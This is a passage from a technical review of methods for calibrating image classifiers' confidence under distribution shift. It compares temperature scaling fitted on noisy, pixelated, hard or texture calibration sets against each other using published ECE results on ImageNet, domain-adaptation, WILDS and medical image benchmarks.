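Tomani and colleagues also tested the calibrators on the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet lacks. The network can't classify these objects correctly, so its confidence should be as low as possible, and the noise-fitted calibrators lowered it substantially more than the clean-fitted ones. This is an easy test, though, because dividing every logit by 100 would lower confidence even further and make the confidence scores useless on familiar objects. The shared classes are also a weak test, because almost any method that lowers confidence will help a badly overconfident network. Mild shifts are a better test, since a correction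 can lower confidence too much on them.

### New photographs and sketches

ImageNet-V2 is a fairly mild shift. It contains new photographs, collected about a decade after ImageNet and meant to match the original as closely as possible. It has three versions, which differ in how the images were selected. ImageNet-Sketch is much further from the original, with black-and-white sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

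*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, the revised version of the paper by Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), tested STS and SAC on both collections with a ResNet-50. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Method | V2, matched frequency | V2, threshold 0.7 | V2, top images | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 8.77 | 4.88 | 3.23 | 22.29 |
| TS, fitted on clean | 4.81 | 2.49 | 1.87 | 16.09 |
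| STS | 4.71 | 2.39 | 1.90 | 15.86 |
| SAC | 4.44 | 2.49 | 1.86 | 10.71 |

Salvador and colleagues conclude that their two methods give the best results, but on ImageNet-V2 neither differs from ordinary temperature scaling by more than 0.4 percentage points. STS is 0.1 points better on two versions and slightly worse on the third, and a different choice of bins could reverse differences that small.

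The sketches leave much more room for improvement. On them, SAC cut the error by 5.4 points compared with ordinary temperature scaling, while STS cut it by only 0.2. SAC chose its temperature after computing the network's mean confidence on the unlabelled sketches, whereas STS used a temperature fixed in advance. Only STS therefore tests whether a simulated set can prepare a network for an unseen shift, and its small gain suggests that such a set hardly helps.

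SAC's result is still evidence of transfer. All six of its temperatures were fitted to clean or pixelated photographs, and at least one worked much better on sketches than the temperature fitted to clean photographs. STS used the same images but pooled them to fit one temperature. The error is so large that the network was almost certainly overconfident on the sketches at most confidence levels, so the change in ECE is roughly the change in mean confidence. STS therefore lowered mean confidence by only about 0.2 points more than ordinary temperature scaling did, and the two methods' temperatures must have been nearly the same.

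SAC also had favourable conditions, because every image in the batch was a sketch, but it still left nearly half of the original error. CPCS and TransCal, which reweight clean images, did worse on the sketches than no correction.

Zou and colleagues reran the noise method and report that methods altering the calibration set improved calibration on some shifted data sets. The noise method probably has the most trouble with mild natural shifts. A temperature fitted with it did worse than no correction on the mildest ImageNet-C corruptions, and it could overshoot in the same way on ImageNet-V2.

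### Changes of domain

Salvador and colleagues found larger gains from a temperature fixed in advance when they tested complete changes of domain. They used Office-Home, which has four kinds of picture, and VisDA-2017, which has 12 classes, with 152,000 computer-rendered images for training and 55,000 photographs for testing.

They trained these networks by domain adaptation, which uses labelled images from the old domain and unlabelled images from the new one. They used half of the new domain's images for training and the other half for testing. The calibration sets contained only images from the old domain, some of them pixelated, but the networks had already been trained on images from the new domain. This makes the results weaker evidence about unseen shifts. An engineer who has enough images from the new domain to train on could also use them for calibration.

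Averaged over all 12 changes of domain in Office-Home, the results were as follows.

| Method | Mean ECE (%) | Uses unlabelled images from the new domain to calibrate |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 13.95 | no |
| TS, fitted on clean | 13.89 | no |
| STS | 12.47 | no |
| SAC | 14.32 | yes |
| TransCal | 11.25 | yes |

STS had a lower error than ordinary temperature scaling on 10 of the 12 changes, but four of them accounted for about 85% of the total gain. The largest gain was on the change from photographs to clip art, where the error fell from 21.4% to 16.0%.

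SAC did worse on average than no correction. On four of the changes, its ECE matches that of ordinary temperature scaling to the last digit, so it evidently chose the clean set. One of the four was the change from artistic pictures to clip art, where the error was 28.1%. Domain adaptation often trains a network to produce similar internal features on both domains. This may also keep its confidence high on the new domain, so that the mean confidence wouldn't reveal the shift.

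Pixelation can also move the correction in the wrong direction. From product pictures to clip art, the error was 26.1% without correction, 27.1% with ordinary temperature scaling, 28.0% with STS and 29.4% with SAC. With an error this large, the network was almost certainly overconfident. If so, pixelating the product pictures lowered the temperature, although the clip art needed a higher one. This can happen if pixelation lowers a network's confidence more than its accuracy.

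For VisDA-2017, Salvador and colleagues trained six networks, each with a different adaptation method. The table gives ECE in per cent, with each network named after its method.

| Network | No correction | TS | STS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 21.10 | 19.24 | 5.33 | 7.83 |
| JAN | 27.46 | 29.85 | 20.03 | 23.66 |
| CDAN | 18.44 | 21.03 | 9.04 | 18.68 |
| MDD | 23.34 | 24.56 | 18.11 | 22.72 |
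| SAFN | 22.93 | 19.55 | 9.45 | 7.05 |
| MCC | 23.58 | 24.03 | 22.38 | 23.32 |

STS lowered the error of every network, from an average of 23.0% with ordinary temperature scaling to 14.1%, but the gains ranged from 1.7 points for MCC to 13.9 for DAN. All six networks faced the same change from rendered images to photographs, and Salvador and colleagues used the same type of pixelation for each, so the differences must come from the networks. Pixelation that works well for one network may therefore not work well for another, even on the same data.

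Office-Home can also be used to test a network on a domain it was not trained on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, trained a ResNet-50 on three of the domains and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each domain. With standard training, the average ECE on the unseen domain was 36.5% without correction and 15.1% after ordinary temperature scaling. On the familiar domains, it was 3.1% after temperature scaling. This leaves plenty of error for STS or the noise method to remove, but Zhang and colleagues did not test either.

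### Altering the test images instead

In *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023) tried a related idea on medical images. They fitted the calibrator on unaltered images and altered each test image instead.

For each test image *x*, they made four randomly altered copies *a*₁(*x*) to *a*₄(*x*), using flips, small rotations, slight zooms, changes in brightness and mild warping. They then averaged the network's logits over the original and the copies:

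$$\bar{z}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\left(z(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{4} z(a_j(x))\right)$$

The calibrator turns this average into probabilities. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 3 on the original image and gaps of 3.2, 2.5, 1 and −0.5 on the copies. The negative gap means the network predicted the other class for that copy. The average gap over all five images is 1.84. At a temperature of 2, this gives a confidence of 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the original alone.

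Averaging the network's predictions over altered copies of an image gives the calibrator information that a simulated calibration set can't provide. If two images both start with a confidence of 0.82, but a slight rotation changes the network's answer on only one of them, averaging can give them different confidences. The method needs five runs of the network for each prediction, and it can change the predicted class.

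Hekler and colleagues trained networks with nine architectures to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The training images came from Queensland, Vienna and Barcelona. The external test images came from New York and Sydney, where hospitals used different imaging equipment and processing. The share of images showing melanoma also differed, from 50% in the calibration set to 45% in Sydney and 26% in New York.

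Averaging over altered copies lowered the Brier score and negative log-likelihood on both external sets for all four calibrators tested (TS, ETS, IR and IRM). Hekler and colleagues do not report ECE for these sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better calibration and how much from better accuracy. On test images from the original hospitals, averaging raised mean accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% and lowered the Brier score, but ECE rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points, depending on the calibrator.

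They also simulated a clinic that accepts the network's answer when its confidence is above a chosen threshold and otherwise asks a dermatologist. The table shows their results for a ResNet-34 on the 830 New York images.

| Minimum confidence | TS: answers accepted | TS: accuracy | TS with altered copies: answers accepted | TS with altered copies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 540 | 75.2% | 540 | 78.7% |
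| 0.90 | 330 | 80.6% | 310 | 83.2% |
| 0.95 | 130 | 83.8% | 119 | 85.7% |

Averaging raised the accuracy of the accepted answers at every threshold, but the network was still overconfident. When its confidence was above 0.95, it was right 86% of the time, while a calibrated network would be right at least 95% of the time. A clinic that trusted those answers would make about three times as many mistakes as it expected.

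Altering test images doesn't always help, either. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that it can worsen the classification of medical images, in a study of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The method assumes that a network's average prediction on altered copies is close to its prediction on the original, and the study found that this assumption fails systematically. Unlike Hekler and colleagues' study, this one used images of only 28 by 28 pixels and averaged probabilities instead of logits.

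### Altered training images on natural data

Zhang and colleagues' results give reason for caution about relying on corruption benchmarks. In one comparison, they tested standard training against AugMix, a method that blends randomly distorted copies of each training image. They used synthetic corruptions and three data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts. Camelyon17 has tissue samples from different hospitals, iWildCam has photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in different places, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. The table gives all results in per cent.

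| Data | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: AugMix | ECE: standard | ECE: AugMix | ECE after TS: standard | ECE after TS: AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 74.1 | 82.5 | 23.5 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.4 | 59.9 | 41.2 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.3 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 22.6 | 36.2 | 12.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 86.8 | 71.0 | 12.2 | 17.0 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| iWildCam | 77.5 | 49.1 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
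| FMoW | 52.3 | 27.5 | 41.9 | 48.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

Before temperature scaling, AugMix lowered ECE on all three synthetic data sets and raised it on all three natural ones. After temperature scaling, it had the lower ECE on iWildCam and FMoW, but this is of little use when the network classifies only 27% of the satellite images correctly. Zhang and colleagues used AugMix's default settings, which may partly explain why the losses in accuracy are so large.

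This is only indirect evidence about simulated calibration sets. AugMix changes the network's weights, and it mostly hurt accuracy on WILDS, which fitting a temperature on distorted images can't affect. But the comparison shows that success on corruptions doesn't always carry over to natural shifts. Salvador and colleagues mention another example, a method by Nado and colleagues (2020) that recomputes some of a network's internal averages on unlabelled test images, which improved accuracy on ImageNet-C but lowered it on ImageNet-V2.

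### Medical, satellite and wildlife images

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested perturbed calibration sets on medical, satellite or wildlife images. Roschewitz and colleagues, whose study includes mammograms, tissue samples and wildlife photographs, discuss the noise method but leave it out of their comparison. *Beyond Overconfidence* covers four biomedical data sets, but for its natural shifts from ImageNet, it fits the calibrators only on ordinary ImageNet images.

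A simulated set may help less on some of these data. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE of networks with standard training to between 3.6% and 6.2% on the three WILDS data sets, compared with 17.2% on CIFAR-10-C. However, WILDS also provides validation images from hospitals and cameras absent from the training data. If Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperature on those images, the calibration set already contained some real shift.

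*MVC-Bench* (2026) suggests that ECE on familiar data is an unreliable basis for choosing a calibration method in medicine. The study tested seven calibration methods on eight medical image-and-text models and ranked the methods by ECE, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. For most of the models tested on retinal disease, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero or negative. A hospital that tested the methods on its own eye scans would therefore learn little about which one would work best at another clinic.

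## Can harder data, several domains or unrelated images do better?

Engineers can prepare a calibrator for unknown shifts without damaging any images. Zou and colleagues discard most of the images that the network gets right. Other researchers collect labelled data from several real sources, or add photographs unrelated to the task. Each approach has beaten ordinary temperature scaling under most of the shifts tested. The success of unrelated photographs is the most surprising, and it suggests that much of the benefit may come simply from lowering confidence.

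### Harder data from the same images

Zou and colleagues' Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble (ACE) blends an ordinary calibrator with a hard one. To build the hard calibration set, they take every image in the ordinary set that the network misclassifies and add a random sample of correctly classified images, one for every ten misclassified. Their ResNet-152 misclassifies about 5,350 of the 25,000 ImageNet images in the ordinary set. Adding 535 correctly classified images gives a hard set of about 5,885, on which the network's accuracy is 9.1%.

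An experiment on unaltered images motivated this design. It used calibration sets drawn from the same ImageNet photographs but with different shares of mistakes. Calibration on ordinary test images was generally good when the share was close to the original, and poorer when it was very different. So the share of mistakes can make a calibrator worse even when the images are unaltered. This supports the suspicion that Gaussian noise beat the four familiar corruptions on CIFAR-10 because it caused more mistakes.

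For each batch of test images, ACE averages the logits from the two calibrators. The weight α is the ratio of mean confidences described earlier, μ_test/μ₀:

$$z_{\text{ACE}} = \alpha\, z_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{hard}}$$

With temperature scaling, this amounts to using a single temperature *T*, where

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}$$

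Suppose the easy set gives a temperature of 1.25 and the hard set gives 5. Then *T* is 1.37 when α = 0.88, as for the foggy batch in the earlier example, and 1.71 when α = 0.64.

Throwing away right answers at random multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same constant at every confidence level, here about 0.027. At a confidence level where the network was right 95% of the time, it is right 34% of the time in the hard set, and where it was right 80% of the time, it is right 10% of the time. The hard set therefore imitates a shift in which right and wrong predictions keep their usual confidences and only their proportions change. Real damage needn't work this way, since blur, for example, may also lower the network's confidence on the images it still gets right.

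The table gives ECE in per cent for the ResNet-152. Renditions are artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and other researchers selected the hard photographs because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

| Calibrator | V2, matched frequency | V2, threshold 0.7 | V2, top images | Sketches | Renditions | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 9.5 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 50.9 |
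| TS, fitted on clean | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 42.6 |
| TS with ACE | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| spline, fitted on clean | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 19.6 | 13.1 | 45.4 |
| spline with ACE | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 31.1 |
| spline, fitted on noise | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 32.4 |

On two of the three versions of ImageNet-V2, the noise-fitted spline did worse than no correction. The ImageNet-C results had suggested this overshoot on mild natural shifts. Including two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, ACE had a lower error than noise in 15 of 18 comparisons. But noise did better on renditions for two of the three networks, by a wide margin for the ResNet-152.

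The comparison favours ACE, however, because it uses the mean confidence of the test images and the noise method uses nothing from them. Zou and colleagues also tried fixed weights, which remove this advantage. A weight of 0.9 improved the spline on average over the six shifted sets and ordinary ImageNet images, but weights of 0.5 and 0.2 made it worse. An engineer without labelled examples of the shift could not know that 0.9 was a good choice.

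ACE also did worse than clean-fitted calibrators on mild corruptions. At severity 1 of ImageNet-C, it raised the error of temperature scaling from 2.5% to 3.0% and that of the spline from 1.8% to 3.7%. At severity 5, it lowered the error of temperature scaling from 7.7% to 4.3% and that of the spline from 11.1% to 4.0%. The figures show an improvement only from severity 3 upwards, although Zou and colleagues claim one on all of these data sets in an appendix caption. On iWildCam, the wildlife photographs, ACE lowered the error of temperature scaling at new locations from 4.8% to 4.0%.

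The weight α responds weakly to severe shifts. Zou and colleagues want it to approach zero when the test data are very far from the training data, but it was still 0.68 for the hard photographs. The network was wrong about most of them and remained fairly confident, so the blend relied mainly on the ordinary calibrator and left an error of 38% with temperature scaling. The weight can't reach zero because a network with *K* classes always has a confidence of at least 1/*K*.

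They tested a simpler alternative that needs only one calibrator. It estimates the error rate on the test images by adding the fall in mean confidence to the error rate on clean images. For the foggy batch in the earlier example, that is 0.10 + (0.95 − 0.84) = 0.21. The engineer then selects calibration images so that the network gets 21% of them wrong, and fits the calibrator on those. On the most severe corruptions, this gave an ECE of 13.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 5.8% on ImageNet-C, compared with 12.6% and 4.8% for ACE. A spline fitted on clean images had ECEs of 33.8% and 11.5%, so most of the gain came from matching the error rate.

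Zou and colleagues also compared ACE with TransCal, which reweights clean images. On the sketches, TransCal lowered a ResNet-50's error from 22.3% to 8.1%, close to ACE's 7.5%. Salvador and colleagues had found that TransCal did worse than no correction on the same data set, so TransCal's results seem to depend heavily on how researchers run it.

### Labelled data from several sources

A calibration set from one hospital may contain few images like those at a new clinic. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by using labelled data from several domains, which need not include the one where the classifier will be used.

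Their argument uses the importance weight *w*(*x*) and makes the same two assumptions as importance weighting, covariate shift and overlap. If ℓ is the log loss at some temperature, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_s[\ell]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}_s(w)\;\mathbb{E}_s[\ell^2]}$$

The loss on the calibration set is closer to the loss on the shifted data when the weights have a smaller variance. In the earlier example, 10% of the calibration images were foggy, compared with 50% of the new camera's images, which gives a variance of 1.78. If data from a second source raise the foggy share of the calibration set to 30%, the variance falls to 0.19. The bound on the gap between the two losses then shrinks to about a third of its previous size, provided the losses stay similar.

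Gong and colleagues tried several ways of using the extra data. The simplest fits one temperature on all the domains together. A more flexible version groups the calibration images by their features, the numbers the network computes just before the logits. It fits a temperature for each group and gives each test image the temperature of the nearest group. Another version fits a regression to the group temperatures, so that it can also assign a temperature to images far from every group.

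On Office-Home, they report an ECE 8.86 percentage points lower than that of the leading domain adaptation methods, even though those methods use unlabelled images from the new domain. Zou and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared this approach with ACE on three domain shifts. On two of them, the approach gave a higher error than no correction. In the shift from artistic pictures to clip art, for example, the error was 12.5% with the approach and 11.8% with no correction. ACE reduced it to 4.8%, again using the test images.

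Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, predict a temperature for each image directly. They fit an ordinary temperature *T*ₖ on each domain *k*, then attach that number to every calibration image from the domain. Finally, they fit a linear regression from an image's features Ψ(*x*) to its temperature:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k}\sum_{i}\bigl(\Psi(x_{i,k})\cdot\theta - T_k\bigr)^2$$

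A new image gets the temperature Ψ(*x*)·θ̂. The engineer can compute this without knowing the image's domain or having other images from it. Two images with the same confidence can get different temperatures if their features differ. More flexible regression methods hardly improved the results.

Their ImageNet-C experiments also show that a pooled score can hide miscalibration within individual domains. They treated each corruption at each severity as a domain and fitted one temperature on clean images and severities 1 and 5. On new images from the same domains, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.1% when they pooled the predictions, but an average of 5.8% when they measured each domain separately. Predicting a temperature for each image lowered this average to 3.8%.

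The next table gives results on domains that Yu and colleagues left out of the calibration set. Each figure is the average of the ECEs for the separate domains, in per cent.

| Test data | Network | No correction | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severities 2–4 | ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ResNet-50 | 11.45 | 7.97 | 5.89 |
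| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | EfficientNet-b1 | 6.37 | 10.45 | 8.31 |
| Microscope images of cells | ResNet-50 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| Photographs of landmarks | ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The strongest evidence comes from the cell images, where each domain is a separate laboratory experiment. Calibration data from only four domains greatly improved calibration on the other 14. The gain on landmarks was much smaller, even with 30 calibration domains.

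The ImageNet-C results are weaker evidence about unseen shifts, because the calibration set included every type of corruption and only the severities were new. Even so, when Yu and colleagues fitted a single temperature on clean images and severities 1 to 4, it did worse than no correction at severity 5 for three of their four networks. STS and the noisy pool with temperature scaling also fit one temperature to a mixture of severities.

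Predicted temperatures did better than no correction on three of the four networks at severity 5. The exception was EfficientNet-b1. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because its training had already made it more robust to severe corruption.

They also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. It adds the weighted average error on the known domains to the distance between the new domain and the closest mixture of the known ones. Two further terms account for the limited amount of data and for whether a single correction suits both the new domain and that mixture, and the latter is small only if one does. Using several domains therefore protects mainly against shifts that resemble a mixture of them.

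Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to require several labelled domains that reliably capture future shifts. An engineer who has only one domain could treat simulated corruptions as the domains and use the same regression. The ImageNet-C experiments do this, but they don't show whether the predicted temperatures would also suit a type of corruption the regression wasn't fitted on.

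### Adding images that belong to no class

Unrelated images are much easier to find. Kim and Kwon used them in energy-based scaling, a method from 2024 that sets a separate temperature for each image. As Roschewitz and colleagues describe it, the method relies on a quantity called energy, computed from the logits:

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Energy contains information that confidence lacks. Logits of 4 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 10 and 7, but their energies are −4.05 and −10.05.

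The engineer first fits an ordinary temperature, *T*_TS. The next step is to fit one bell curve, *P*_right, to the energies of images that the network classifies correctly, and another, *P*_wrong, to the energies of its mistakes and of the unrelated images. The temperature for an image is then

$$T(z) = T_{\text{TS}} - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(z))$$

Fitting θ₁ and θ₂ minimises the squared difference between the network's probabilities and the labels. Unrelated images have a label of zero for every class. Probabilities must add up to one, so the network comes closest to these labels by giving every class the same probability.

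Suppose *T*_TS = 1.5, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2. An image whose energy is typical of right answers (*P*_right = 0.30, *P*_wrong = 0.05) gets a temperature of 1.30, and one whose energy is typical of mistakes (*P*_right = 0.05, *P*_wrong = 0.25) gets 1.95. With two classes and a logit gap of 3, their confidences are 0.91 and 0.82.

Kim and Kwon reported that energy-based scaling gave better calibration than many other methods on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that such comparisons are unfair, because energy-based scaling has access to unrelated images that the other calibrators normally lack. They therefore gave the other calibrators the same images and also tested energy-based scaling without them.

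For unrelated images, they followed Kim and Kwon in using a collection of photographs of textures. A texture photograph has no correct label in a medical task, but temperature scaling needs one. They assign each texture photograph equally to all *C* classes, so that in a task with five classes, each class gets 0.2. They mix these photographs with the ordinary calibration images and fit the temperature as usual. The loss for a texture photograph is

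$$\ell_{\text{texture}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log p_k$$

This is lowest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/*C*.

### A test on eight natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the calibrators on eight tasks. None of the shifts was a synthetic corruption.

| Images | Classes | What changed in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Living17) | 17 | the subtypes within each class |
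| Photographs (Entity30) | 30 | the subtypes within each class |
| Tissue samples | 2 | staining, at other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | scanner, patients and share of disease |
| Retina images | 5 | equipment, patients and share of disease |
| Mammograms | 4 | scanner |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | location and mix of species |
| Photographs (DomainNet) | 345 | photographs replaced by sketches, clip art and other pictures |

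They trained every network with five losses: standard cross-entropy (the negative log-likelihood), label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, and focal loss. Label smoothing moves a small part of each label to the other classes, and entropy regularisation rewards less confident predictions. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

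Of the 420 models, 240 were trained from scratch, one for each combination of six network types, five losses and eight tasks. The other 180 started from large pretrained networks. The ten post-hoc methods included temperature scaling, IRM, energy-based scaling and a combination of temperature scaling with class-by-class isotonic regression. Adding density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how unfamiliar an image is to the network, had mixed effects.

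Calibrators fitted with texture photographs gave the best ECE and Brier scores under shift on all eight tasks, whichever loss the network was trained with. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent method and did at least as well as energy-based scaling, which is far more complicated. The same pattern held for models that started from pretrained networks.

A statistical test on the models trained from scratch supports this. Roschewitz and colleagues ranked the combinations of loss and calibrator for every network type and task, and compared the ranks. Adding textures made a significant difference, but calibrators that all had textures didn't differ significantly. This suggests that the choice of images matters more than the choice of calibrator, though the calibrators may not be equally good, since a test that compares so many pairs at once can miss small differences.

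The best number of texture photographs varied by task. For most calibrators and tasks, using about 10% as many textures as images in the ordinary calibration set gave a good compromise between shifted and unchanged data, so the experiments used that proportion throughout. This choice was evidently based on results from the shifted test data, which an engineer wouldn't have in advance. On several tasks, textures also made calibration on unchanged data substantially worse.

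Changing the training loss also improved calibration under shift. Among networks without post-hoc correction, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained with the standard loss. They did not differ significantly from networks corrected with textures. But once networks had a post-hoc calibrator, no training loss consistently beat the standard one.

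### Why do texture photographs help with mammograms?

A photograph of a texture looks nothing like a mammogram from a different scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the networks' features for textures and test images, and found that the two were much closer in some tasks than in others. The textures helped whether they were close or not, so resemblance to the test images can't be the main reason they help.

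The mathematics of temperature scaling suggests a simpler one. For a single image with label weights *y*ₖ, the loss changes with 1/*T* at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial (1/T)} = \sum_{k} p_k z_k - \sum_{k} y_k z_k$$

For a texture photograph, the second sum is the plain average of the logits. The first is an average that gives more weight to larger logits, so it is never smaller than the second. The loss on a texture photograph therefore never rises when *T* rises. Adding such photographs to the calibration set can raise the fitted temperature but never lower it, regardless of the task or what the photographs show.

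The imaginary network from earlier had a logit gap of 3, an accuracy of 82% on clean images and a temperature of 2. Suppose the engineer adds 100 texture photographs to 1,000 calibration images, and the network's logit gap on the textures is also 3. The temperature rises to 2.26. On clean images, confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.79, which is 3 points too low. On the blurred images, where accuracy was 60%, confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.74, so the textures slightly reduce the overconfidence even though they provide no information about blur.

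This explains why textures can help with mammograms when a network is overconfident on images from new scanners, as networks under shift usually are. It also implies that textures would worsen calibration for a network that is underconfident under shift.

The textures may still provide some useful information about the network. If its logit gap on the textures were 5 instead of 3, the fitted temperature would be 2.62 instead of 2.26. A network that is more confident about meaningless images therefore gets a larger correction, and it may also be too confident on images from a new scanner. Researchers could test whether this matters by comparing the texture method with multiplying every clean temperature by the same number, such as 1.2. Roschewitz and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

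### Why the benefit reverses for ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three networks at a time. For these averaged predictions, textures often worsened calibration under shift, notably on retina images, mammograms and tissue samples, and did even more harm on unchanged data. It made no difference whether the researchers corrected the networks before or after averaging.

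Lower confidence would explain this too. Suppose three networks give "diseased" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for the same X-ray. Their average is 0.7, so the disagreement has already lowered the confidence. Networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, so an ensemble lowers its confidence most where a single network is likely to be overconfident. If textures have also raised each network's temperature, the ensemble can become underconfident. Salvador and colleagues saw something similar when their correction, fitted on low-contrast images, raised the ECE of an ensemble.

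For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling, without textures, to each network before averaging. Correcting the average instead gave better calibration on unchanged data but worse calibration under shift.

### Textures or noise?

Roschewitz and colleagues object that the noise method can work only to the extent that random changes to the images capture the shifts the classifier will encounter. Their own results weaken this objection, because texture photographs improve calibration under changes of scanner and staining even though they capture neither.

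Some of the noisy images have the same effect on the fit as textures. At the lowest accuracy target, which accounts for about a tenth of the noisy pool, the noise reduces the network to guessing, so its output is unrelated to the original label. If the classes are equally common, the average log loss on these images is the same as if each image had equal label weights for all classes. The other noise levels contain recognisable objects, which could help a flexible calibrator learn how accuracy falls as confidence falls, which textures can't. But they also add many more mistakes to the pool.

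The benchmark has no noise-perturbed sets, so it can't show whether noise or textures work better on natural shifts. A fair comparison would use the same networks and calibration images for both methods, and vary both the amount of noise and the number of textures. Otherwise, textures might do better only because adding 10% textures lowers confidence by a more suitable amount than using a pool in which half the predictions are wrong.

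## What does calibrating for shift cost on unchanged data?

Calibrating a network for shift usually lowers its confidence, which leaves it underconfident when the data hasn't changed. Calibrating with noise, pixelation or texture photographs can have this side effect, and it is hard to avoid with a single temperature. More flexible calibrators help in some cases, but correcting each image differently is more promising.

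### One temperature for two levels of accuracy

Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 3 on every image. It is right on 95.3% of clean images and 81.8% of shifted ones. Its original confidence is 0.953, so the ideal temperature is 1 for clean images and 2 for shifted ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of each has an accuracy of 88.5%, and fitting matches the confidence to that figure:

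$$\sigma(3/T) = 0.885 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{3}{\ln(0.885/0.115)} \approx 1.47$$

The confidence is now 0.885 everywhere, about 7 percentage points too low on clean images and 7 too high on shifted ones.

Neither isotonic regression nor SAC can do better here, because all the images start with the same confidence.

A more flexible calibration method does help when the shift changes the network's confidence. Suppose clean images have a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 98.2%, while shifted images have a gap of 1.5 and an accuracy of 62.2%. A single temperature fitted on equal numbers of both is about 1.46, which leaves confidence 4 points too low on clean images and 11 points too high on shifted ones. Isotonic regression can keep the confidence on clean images at 0.982 and lower it on shifted images from 0.818 to 0.622, so that it matches accuracy on both.

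### The cost at each severity

Tomani and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet images ranging from clean to severely damaged. On clean images, TS-P, ETS-P and TS-IR-P had much higher calibration errors than the same calibrators fitted in the ordinary way. Their errors were about as high as with no correction.

They show these results only in a plot, but a related paper suggests how large the loss is. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, tested calibrators on clean images with several of the same network types. They also introduced parameterized temperature scaling (PTS), in which a small neural network computes a temperature for each image from its ten largest logits. The table gives ECE in per cent on clean ImageNet images, with every calibrator fitted on clean images.

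| Network | No correction | TS | ETS | PTS | IRM | IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.26 | 1.85 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 2.86 | 6.60 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.39 | 2.17 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 2.88 | 6.55 |
| DenseNet-169 | 6.13 | 1.97 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 2.74 | 6.61 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.98 | 5.91 | 2.94 | 1.43 | 3.05 | 6.19 |

For a ResNet-50, losing the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling would raise calibration error by about 4 points, back to its uncorrected level. The model probably also goes from overconfident to underconfident.

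IR-P did much better. Tomani and colleagues report that its error on clean images was no worse than that of ordinary calibrators. IRM-P also performed much better than the temperature-based methods under small shifts. They conclude that calibrating for shift with isotonic regression involves only a minor trade-off.

Part of that conclusion is easy to meet. In the table, ordinary isotonic regression has a higher error on clean images than no correction for all four networks, so there was no improvement for the noise to remove. The claim that IR-P matched the best ordinary calibrators is much stronger, because it implies that noise improved isotonic regression even on clean images. This is possible, since the noisy pool contains ten copies of each image and may prevent overfitting to a few clean examples.

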